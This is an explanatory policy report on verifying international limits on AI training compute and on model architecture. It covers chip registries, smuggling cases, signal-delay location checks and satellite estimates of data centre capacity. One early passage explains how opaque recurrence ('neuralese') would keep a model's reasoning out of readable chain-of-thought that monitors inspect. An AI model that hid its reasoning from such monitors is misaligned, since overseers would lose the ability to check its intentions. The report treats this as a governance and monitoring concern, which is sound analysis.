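# Verifying limits on AI compute and limits on AI architecture

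## What is being compared, and what does it take to verify a rule?

A government or treaty body can limit artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting compute or architecture. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the hardware that supplies it. Architecture is the design of a model: which operations it performs, in what order, and how their results feed into one another. A compute control caps chips, data centres or the amount of calculation in a single project. An architectural restriction forbids certain designs, whatever hardware they run on. Both need verification, which means checking that everyone bound by a rule obeys it, because a state is unlikely to hold back if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

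One example of a compute limit is a rule that no training run may use more than 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. An example of an architecture limit is a rule that no model may reason through opaque recurrence, which means feeding its internal numerical state back into itself without passing it through readable text.

The first rule already exists as draft treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. That ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute by the estimates the paper uses.

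The second rule is more a worry than a draft law. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), the AI safety group Redwood Research warns that opaque recurrence could quickly make models' reasoning much harder to monitor. The group asks companies for regular reports verified by outsiders, but does not ask for a ban.

### Chips, training runs and readable reasoning

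An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Frontier developers wire thousands of them together in data centres. A training run sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly passing data through the model and adjusting the weights. Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second and a training run's size in total FLOP.

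An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, and sixteen would take about two years. Real runs take longer because they fall well short of peak speed. Scher and colleagues set the limit in their treaty at sixteen, so nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The size of any stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s with the same computing power.

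Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a fixed number of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens and transforms the result. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer. Each pass through the layers therefore allows only a limited number of sequential calculation steps. In an ordinary transformer, the last layer's results can return to the first layer only as a token.

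This is why models that write more can reason further. A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes for itself while working towards an answer. The forum essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares it to scratch paper, because once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can start fresh on the next step. People can also read this text, and so can a second model used to check it for bad intentions. With opaque recurrence, the model instead passes a list of numbers round the loop, nicknamed neuralese, which nobody can read directly.

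### What an inspector would look for

An inspector could start checking the FLOP cap from outside the building, without seeing any code. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed and by the time they ran gives the most computation they could have done. A site that ran a thousand H100s for one week could have done at most about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so it cannot have broken the rule unless it pooled its chips with another site.

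Larger sites need closer inspection, because a big data centre can easily exceed the ceiling without doing anything wrong. The inspector then has to learn how its owner divided the work. One way is to calculate a training run's total compute from the model itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the model's architecture, its size and the volume of its training data among the factors that determine how much compute a run needs. An inspector checking a compute limit may therefore have to ask about architecture too.

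An inspector checking the ban on opaque recurrence has no obvious external upper bound to start from, since a transformer with an extra loop can run on the same chips as one without. The inspector wants the code that defines the model and some proof that the developer actually uses it. With a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that code stays with the developer.

A developer knows its model's architecture, because someone at the company wrote it down. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, warns that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify "even by their own developers", but it is referring to interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained model. The difficulty with architecture is convincing an outsider who has good reason to distrust the company, when the company has good reason to keep that outsider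 away from its code.

The two rules also apply at different times. A limit on training compute applies only until training ends, when the run's FLOP total is fixed, but a ban on opaque recurrence applies every time the model runs. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so verifiers would have to look for operations far smaller than a frontier training run.

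### Declared and undeclared

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break down the verifier's job in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. They adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and tested their findings in 18 expert interviews, but the paper has not been formally peer reviewed. In their scheme, the inspected party first declares, in confidence, which large collections of AI chips it owns and what it does with them. The verifier must then establish that the declared activity obeys the rule and that nothing important is missing from the declaration.

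Each half splits again, which gives four subgoals. Applied to the two example rules, they come out like this:

| Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | Cap on training FLOP | Ban on opaque recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: declarations are accurate | The declared run really produced the declared model | The declared code really is what trained the model and now runs it |
| 1.B: declared activity complies | The total is at or below 10^24 FLOP | The design contains no forbidden loop |
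| 2.A: declared data centres have no undeclared uses | No secret training run on declared chips | No secret model on declared chips |
| 2.B: no undeclared data centres or large scattered stocks of chips | No hidden site big enough to break the cap | No hidden site running a forbidden design |

The bottom two rows are nearly the same for both rules. A state that fears a rival's secret neuralese model has to account for the rival's chips just as it would under a FLOP cap, because a model with a forbidden design still needs chips to run on. A narrower rule might not require this accounting. Baker and colleagues point out that some subgoals become unnecessary or simpler when the claim is modest, and a regulator who cares only about the one model a company sells to the public has much less to search for than a treaty partner who wants to know that no forbidden model exists anywhere.

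The main difference is in row 1.B. To check the cap, the verifier compares a number with a limit, but to check the ban, it needs a definition of the forbidden loop that two hostile parties would apply in the same way. One candidate is opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) as the longest chain of computation in a model that does not pass through a readable step. Baker and colleagues include architecture, under "code", among the things their methods could check, but only if someone can first state the rule in terms of measurable properties, a task they leave to others.

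Baker and colleagues also point out that a verification regime is only about as effective as its weakest part. Suppose a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations, 90% of non-compliant ones and 90% of secret uses of known data centres, but only 30% of hidden data centres. A cheat who knows this will build a hidden data centre, so the regime as a whole is only about 30% effective. Extra effort on the stronger parts adds almost nothing. Baker and colleagues acknowledge an exception, which is that a cheat could also combine small violations in every category, each too small to be noticed.

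Other researchers have already begun to divide the work along these lines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the owner can later show that the declared work accounts for the traffic. This serves subgoals 1.A and 2.A. It does not address whether the declared work was permitted or whether there is an undeclared data centre elsewhere.

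Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, instead divide the problem into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the agreement, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. The last two tasks in effect split subgoal 2.B into chips not yet made and chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because small sites look like ordinary buildings, of which there are many. This prediction rests on argument rather than trials and covers only technical feasibility, but it suggests which row of the table is likely to hold the 30%.

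None of this shows that a verifier could complete the four subgoals today. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the technical methods until research and infrastructure advance substantially. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude that rules for what data centres compute would be unverifiable if implemented now, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

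### Four properties of compute

The case for governing AI through its hardware rests on four properties of compute that Sastry and colleagues set out in 2024. Compute is *detectable* because a cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs a large building. It is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is *quantifiable* because people can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its *supply chain is concentrated*. According to a more recent account by Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

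The UN board lists the same four properties but puts a fifth before them, that compute is *necessary*, because frontier models need enormous amounts of it. If algorithms improved until a dangerous model needed only a few dozen chips, counting chips would no longer protect anyone, even though the chips would still be countable and TSMC would still have made them.

The same properties make a fair test for architecture.

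- Does a forbidden design leave any mark that an outsider could pick up, in power use, in network traffic, or in how the finished model behaves?
- Once researchers have published a design, can anyone keep a developer from using it?
- Is there a number that would tell a forbidden design from a permitted one, and would two inspectors arrive at the same number?
- How many organisations could build a frontier model around a forbidden design, and does any of them depend on a supplier who could refuse?

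As a first guess, Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties, and algorithms low on detectability and excludability and medium on the other two. To support the low rating for excludability, they cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The ratings are their judgement, not measurements, and "algorithms" includes architecture, training methods and everything else in the source code. A single architectural feature could be easier or harder to check than the category as a whole.

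### How to judge a method, and what access it needs

A verification method can fail by missing a violation or by raising a false alarm about someone who has complied. When violations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more false leads than real ones. Suppose a satellite survey covers 10,000 industrial buildings, one of which hides a data centre, and it wrongly flags 1% of the others. Inspectors then have about a hundred false leads for one real one, and each false lead may cause a diplomatic incident.

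Verification also has to catch violations quickly. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask for warning signs that are "early and reliable", with "early" meaning before the cheat has gained a meaningful advantage. If a thousand chips can break a 10^24 FLOP cap in a few weeks, a yearly inspection will find the violation only after the model has been trained.

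The last measure is intrusiveness, meaning how much a check exposes that the inspected party has a legitimate reason to hide. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. Baker and colleagues consider a declaration of which chips a company *owns* much less sensitive than a declaration of how it *uses* them, because the second contains the model weights and algorithms that are the company's main assets. Architecture is the second kind of information, so a limit on architecture starts out more intrusive to check than a limit on compute.

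Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods and sort them by whose cooperation they require. Five need no consent from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They call these national technical means, an old arms-control term for methods such as satellite surveillance. Three more require inspectors to enter data centres, chip factories or the offices of AI developers. Such access has precedents. The New START treaty, for example, gave the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year to count each other's nuclear weapons. The remaining two, location tracking and automatic reporting of forbidden uses, depend on features that chip manufacturers would have to agree to build into their chips. The millions of chips already in use are a separate problem. The UN board found that expert estimates for the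 hardware route ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Fewer of these methods suit a restriction on architecture. Wasil and colleagues concede that national technical means have limited power to reveal violations in software, which includes a model's architecture. The best fit on their list is inspection of AI developers, with code review and interviews of key staff. They also note that a developer could defeat inspection by hiding the code or by doing the work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer.

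## How completely can AI chips be tracked from the factory to the data centre?

Whether a rule limits compute or architecture, a verifier needs to know how many AI chips exist and where they are to rule out hidden data centres. Chips are easiest to count at the start of the supply chain, where a handful of companies handle almost all of them. Counting gets much harder once the chips are shipped to customers inside finished servers.

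Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) argues that verifiers should track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, and Scher is also first author of the draft treaty with the 10^24 FLOP cap. They think a covert data centre may be hard to find, and that distributed training (training one model across many sites joined by slower links) lets a cheat replace one conspicuous building with many ordinary ones. All of those sites still need chips, which very few factories can make. MIRI's *Summary* of the report adds that many data centres do not train AI, so a search for buildings turns up many irrelevant ones.

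MIRI's staff also helped with *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement is more optimistic about finding data centres, and argues that states could locate every relevant one, partly by satellite, as long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. That may be true of companies with nothing to hide, but a treaty would change their behaviour. Scher and Thiergart expect anyone who breaks a ban on large training runs to spread the work out. They would monitor both chips and data centres but rely more on the chips.

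### From the lithography machine to the server rack

A designer such as Nvidia, AMD or Google sends the layout of a new chip to a manufacturer, which prints it onto silicon wafers. Printing the finest patterns requires ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies supplement says each machine is the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons, and estimates that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. A verifier could plausibly keep a list of every such machine in the world.

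TSMC's fabrication plants are mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and several stacks of memory side by side on a shared base. TSMC also does most of this packaging for Nvidia.

Packaging is probably the best stage at which to count AI chips, because it turns wafers and parts, some of which will fail testing, into finished chips that can each carry an identity. The memory makers' sales give the verifier a second count. If they sold enough memory stacks for 5.2 million processors while the packaging plants reported 5 million, someone would have to explain the difference.

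The near-monopolies end at server assembly. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Super Micro and others build the chips into servers and sell them to cloud companies and resellers, and none of them controls the flow of chips as TSMC does. Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023), in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, counted fewer than a dozen companies that sold chips powerful enough to fall under US export controls. But these companies sell millions of chips a year, most of them individually small enough to fit in a shoebox.

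The evidence indicates that most chips start in Taiwan and then take different routes. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* describes an alleged scheme in which servers assembled in the United States went through Taiwan to another company, which repackaged them for China. Another alleged route ran from California through Malaysia and Singapore. Prosecutors have also described a warehouse in Houston where workers relabelled the goods. These cases show which countries smugglers favour, but they do not identify an airport or harbour that all the cargo must pass through, and tracking would be easier if there were one.

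A government can create a checkpoint for chips by law. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to allow case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, explain that these chips could not go straight from Taiwan to China but had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, so that Washington could collect a 25% tariff. Every licensed H200 therefore passed through a known point, although smugglers had no reason to send their chips through it.

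Other proposals try to extend the record beyond the factory. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends certified distributors, approved shipping firms and digital waybills, which are harder to forge than paper ones. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. This gives officials more paperwork on shipments to some of the countries where chips disperse.

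### Made, destroyed, located, missing

A chip registry would link these records. Schneider and his co-authors propose a version in which every controlled chip gets a unique number at the factory. Sellers report the first sale and any resale, loss or destruction, and inspectors visit a random sample of registered owners to check that they still have their chips. If everyone follows these steps, each chip has a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held it since manufacture.

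The registry as a whole then has to obey an accounting identity:

**missing = made − destroyed − located**

Suppose factories have made 5 million chips, owners have scrapped 200,000 and inspectors can account for 4.7 million. That leaves 100,000 missing, or 2% of production. Although 2% would be a small error in most inventories, 100,000 chips is about as many as a cutting-edge training run needs, according to the MIRI supplement. The draft treaty allows groups of at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and 100,000 H100s could form more than 5,800 groups of 17.

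Some missing chips would have an innocent explanation, such as a lost form or a server that somebody threw away without telling the registry, so a positive number does not prove cheating. Zero does not prove compliance either, because a cheat can falsify any term on the right-hand side. A false scrapping certificate gets a missing chip counted as "destroyed", and a convincing fake in the right rack gets it counted as "located". A chip from a secret production line is never counted as "made".

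Random inspections can reveal even a small share of missing chips if the inspectors can trust what they see. If 2% of chips were missing, 5,000 checks of one randomly chosen chip each would almost certainly find some absences, and about 100 on average. The same number of checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one absence if only 0.046% of the chips were missing, or 2,300 out of 5 million. Schneider and colleagues similarly estimate that 5,000 inspections a year, on an annual budget of less than $5 million, would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer.

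A failed check shows that a chip is missing, but not where it went. The calculation also assumes that an inspector can tell the registered chip from something else with the same number on it.

### What smugglers have got away with

The United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but without a registry to track the chips. Its export controls are the closest thing to a large field trial of relying on licences and occasional inspections, and estimates of smuggling are a rough guide to the "missing" term.

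Early estimates of how many controlled chips were reaching China were low. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) expected hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands, to arrive that year. Yet three months earlier, Schneider et al. had cited reports of 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips already in the country.

By 2025 the think tank CNAS had changed its view. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Grunewald and Fist fed public evidence, such as online listings, into a probabilistic model, which turns ranges for the uncertain inputs into a range for the total.

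The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* research series in April 2026, is that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. This is higher than the CNAS figure partly because CNAS counted chips in a single year, while Epoch AI's figure is a cumulative total in which a newer chip can count as more than one H100.

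This estimate uses two methods. One adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The other multiplies the number of black-market vendors by the size of their deals, based on what journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI cautions that the sum of allegations is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because courts have yet to test most of them and some diversion has presumably gone unnoticed. The second method also uses parts of the 2024 CNAS estimate, so agreement between Epoch AI and CNAS would not be independent confirmation.

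The width of the range matters more to a verifier than the median. After several years of work by journalists, prosecutors and researchers, the two ends of the range are still 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart. A verifier could not use an estimate this uncertain to show that a treaty partner was hiding fewer than 100,000 chips.

Comparing customs records can help detect smuggling. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling, and countries do not always classify trade in the same way. The comparison needed no inspectors or cooperation from smugglers, but it came too late to stop the servers and does not show which buildings they went to.

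In March 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over $2.5 billion worth of servers. Super Micro's own compliance team had counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. The indictment also describes a recording from December 2025, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, in which a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, and others use a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers.

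Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

Smugglers had used the sticker trick before. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen quoted a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. A registry that relied on printed numbers would have listed the servers in China as accounted for. The 5,000 random checks would have found much less than calculated, because the calculation assumes that a smuggled chip is missing when inspectors look for it, and these smugglers could show them a relabelled server.

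In other cases the deception mostly involved false paperwork. Prosecutors in Tampa allege that the buyer of a shipment was a real-estate company that had never completed a property deal. In Houston, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that did not exist. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he sent servers to China through third countries with false papers.

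Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the alleged shipments in Lui's case took place in 2023 and 2024. If the allegations are true, buyers in China could have been running those servers for about two years before the arrest. That delay may be acceptable in criminal law, but it is too long for a treaty under which a few weeks of computing could break the cap.

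Insiders who build the dummy servers and swap the stickers might shorten the delay by informing on the scheme. Sun's plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. The US Senate has passed a bill, described in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. The bill still needed House approval.

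### Checking location by signal delay

A better check would have the chip itself prove where it is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

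An owner can prove that a chip is close to a landmark, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away. Which places a fast reply rules out depends on where the landmark is. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore rules out mainland China, which is more than 1,800 km away. The same reply to a landmark in Taiwan would not rule out the mainland, because the strait between them is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A landmark on Taiwan's side of the strait would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to do so.

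*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares delay measurements with more familiar methods such as GPS. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but equipment that costs about $200 can fake the signal, and the signal may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Delay measurements are accurate only to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the method, but they are harder to fake and probably need no new hardware. The institute estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

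Estimates differ on how precisely working systems can locate a chip. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology figure of about 20 miles at best, while the experts whom Tang and Tran consulted put it at a few hundred miles. Those experts saw location checks mainly as a way to decide where to send inspectors, for instance when a chip stops responding or appears in an unexpected country.

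Some of that precision comes from assumptions a cheat can exploit. A verifier may assume that signals take as long as they usually do on the public internet, where detours and congestion slow them down. An owner with a private fibre line can send signals faster than that, making a distant chip look closer. A cautious verifier would use the physical speed limit instead and accept a larger circle of possible locations.

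The more serious weakness is that someone could extract the chip's key. Timing a reply shows where the key is, and the chip is in the same place only if nobody has taken the key out of it. Suppose a smuggler has a chip in Shenzhen that should be in Kuala Lumpur. Forwarding the landmark's messages to Shenzhen will not work, because the extra 2,500 km each way adds about 25 milliseconds. But if the smuggler can copy the key to an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer will answer on time while the chip works in Shenzhen, cut off from the landmarks. Scher and Thiergart regard key extraction as the main security problem for location checks, and MIRI adds that current chips are not built to withstand a well-resourced attacker.

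If every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to extract each one separately. IAPS thinks that location checks combined with a central registry would make faking at scale impractical for almost anyone except a state. That is encouraging for export controls, where many of the opponents are resellers and front companies, but less reassuring for a treaty between the United States and China, where the suspected cheat would be a state.

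### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already sells a partial version of such a system. Its Fleet Intelligence software, generally available since May 2026, uses a program on the server to read data from the chips and send it to Nvidia's cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses signal delay. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing on chip diversion, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

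Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small number compared with a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software runs on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can be cryptographically verified as genuine. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement. It also plans physical inspections after delivery, but according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

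A front company that plans to send its chips to China will not run the software voluntarily. If the software were required, a failure to report would at least be suspicious. A bigger problem for a treaty is that the data goes to Nvidia, an American company that also profits from selling the chips. US officials may accept that arrangement, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust Nvidia's reports about chips in Texas.

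The Chip Security Act would require some tracking of exported chips under US law. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether anyone has diverted them. Permitted mechanisms include location checks by signal and "periodic" on-site audits, so the department could comply without any chip reporting its location.

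Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that periodic audits give owners time to move incriminating things. The allegations about the hair dryer suggest that she has a point. If an owner knows about an inspection a day in advance, the result depends partly on how well the owner prepares.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's November announcement makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend,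 at least for newer chips and cooperative customers.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had just agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

### The chips that no registry would see

Even if the United States and its allies built a strict registry in 2027, with keys that nobody could extract, millions of chips would already be in use. The verifier would have to establish an initial inventory of these chips, and much of it would depend on what the owners declare.

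Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of them smuggled. Owners of smuggled chips have a reason to hide them. Sales records identify each chip's first buyer but may be useless after a resale or two. There is also no reliable public total to compare a declaration with. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts one, but its author hopes that the US government has a better count that it keeps secret.

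This gap should shrink in one respect as old chips break down and newer ones outclass them. But better algorithms may let a cheater do more with the old chips, which is why the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement urges governments to start tracking now, even if they are not yet convinced that AI is dangerous. Each year of delay adds another year's production to the stock that has to be inventoried when tracking starts.

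China's own production is the other gap, and it is growing. The latest figure for Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, is 572,000 shipped within China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The figure comes from Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman. He gives no source for it, and he is arguing that export controls have helped Chinese chipmakers.

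The figure of 572,000 chips is hard to reconcile with what Tang and Tran reported in February. They cited an estimate that just under a million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips made by Chinese factories in 2026, which implies fewer than 500,000. Both figures could be right if many of Huawei's chips are too weak to count as comparable, or if some came from existing stock. A verifier would need to know which explanation is right, because 572,000 chips could amount to very different numbers of H100-equivalents.

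These chips affect the "made" term in the accounting identity. TSMC's records do not cover chips made elsewhere, so the verifier would have to either place inspectors inside Chinese factories or trust a Chinese declaration. If Huawei kept up the reported pace, it would ship about 1.1 million chips a year. Leaving a tenth of them out of the declaration would hide about 110,000 chips every year, more than the 100,000 missing from the earlier example, and the registry would still balance.

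According to Eastland, ASML expects to earn about 20% of its 2026 revenue in China, so Chinese chip factories evidently still depend on imported machines. While that remains true, a record of those machines would give outsiders a rough upper limit on what the factories can produce, though not a count of what they did produce.

That hold may not last. Tang and Tran warn that each new layer of monitoring gives China another reason to do without American chips, and so shortens the time American companies have any influence over its AI industry. Nvidia has already stopped selling licensed H200s to China. More of China's new chips are therefore likely to come from factories whose output foreign verifiers can only estimate.

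## What can satellites show about AI data centres?

A large stock of unregistered chips needs a building, a power supply and cooling, which are usually visible in satellite images. The fullest public record of AI data centres is a database from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation. In late November 2026 it covered 96 sites, whose computing equipment had a combined power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts (GW). With cooling and other overheads, the sites could draw 19.6 GW, more than New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

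### Finding a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts usually first learn of a data centre from a news story, company announcement or social media post, then look for it on a map. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land and found likely buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by chance, including Amazon and Microsoft buildings they came across while searching for Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

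A data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory, so analysts look for three features together: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top; a row of backup diesel generators along the side; and an electrical substation nearby. In China, the substation is often inside its own building, with only the cables visible.

Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are coarse, at about ten metres per pixel, but frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a commercial image with pixels of 30 cm or less.

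### From fans to megawatts to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system gives a rough idea of how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a cooling unit's type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans to predict how much heat the unit can remove.

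One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) from those numbers. A permit document states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which comes to about 212 MW by standard conversions, a difference of less than 1%.

Some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so the power used for computing (IT power) is a little lower than the cooling capacity. Epoch AI assumes that cooling capacity falls between IT power and the whole facility's power draw, which it takes to be at most 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and 1.4 times for most others. This puts the Omaha building's IT power between 175 and 210 MW. Dividing its cooling capacity by 1.1, halfway between 1 and 1.2, gives about 191 MW.

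Suppose the building holds chips with the speed of an H100 and the same power rating of 700 watts. Memory, networking and other equipment also need power, so where there is no suitable server data sheet, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rating by 1.74. Each chip then accounts for about 1,220 watts, and 191 MW would supply about 157,000 chips. Google relies heavily on its own TPUs, however, so for a real estimate the analysts would work out which TPUs it was installing when the building opened and convert their combined speed into H100-equivalents. They compare speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. This is roughly double its speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is the basis for the usual figure of 10^15. A treaty would have to specify which arithmetic it uses.

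Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Omaha building, the estimate of 157,000 chips could therefore mean anything from about 112,000 to 220,000, even if the guess about chip type is right. The product specifications would allow errors of a factor of two. Where the analysts had another figure for comparison, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. However, they had used some of that reference data to tune the model, so errors on unfamiliar sites may be larger.

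This estimate is easily good enough for some purposes, such as deciding whether to inspect the building. An inspector would want to visit either way, because 112,000 or 220,000 H100s running at top speed would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. The estimate is much too rough for checking that a chip registry adds up. The two ends of the range for this one building are 108,000 chips apart, which is more than the 100,000 missing chips in the earlier example.

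Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error than the model's usual one. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, though it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

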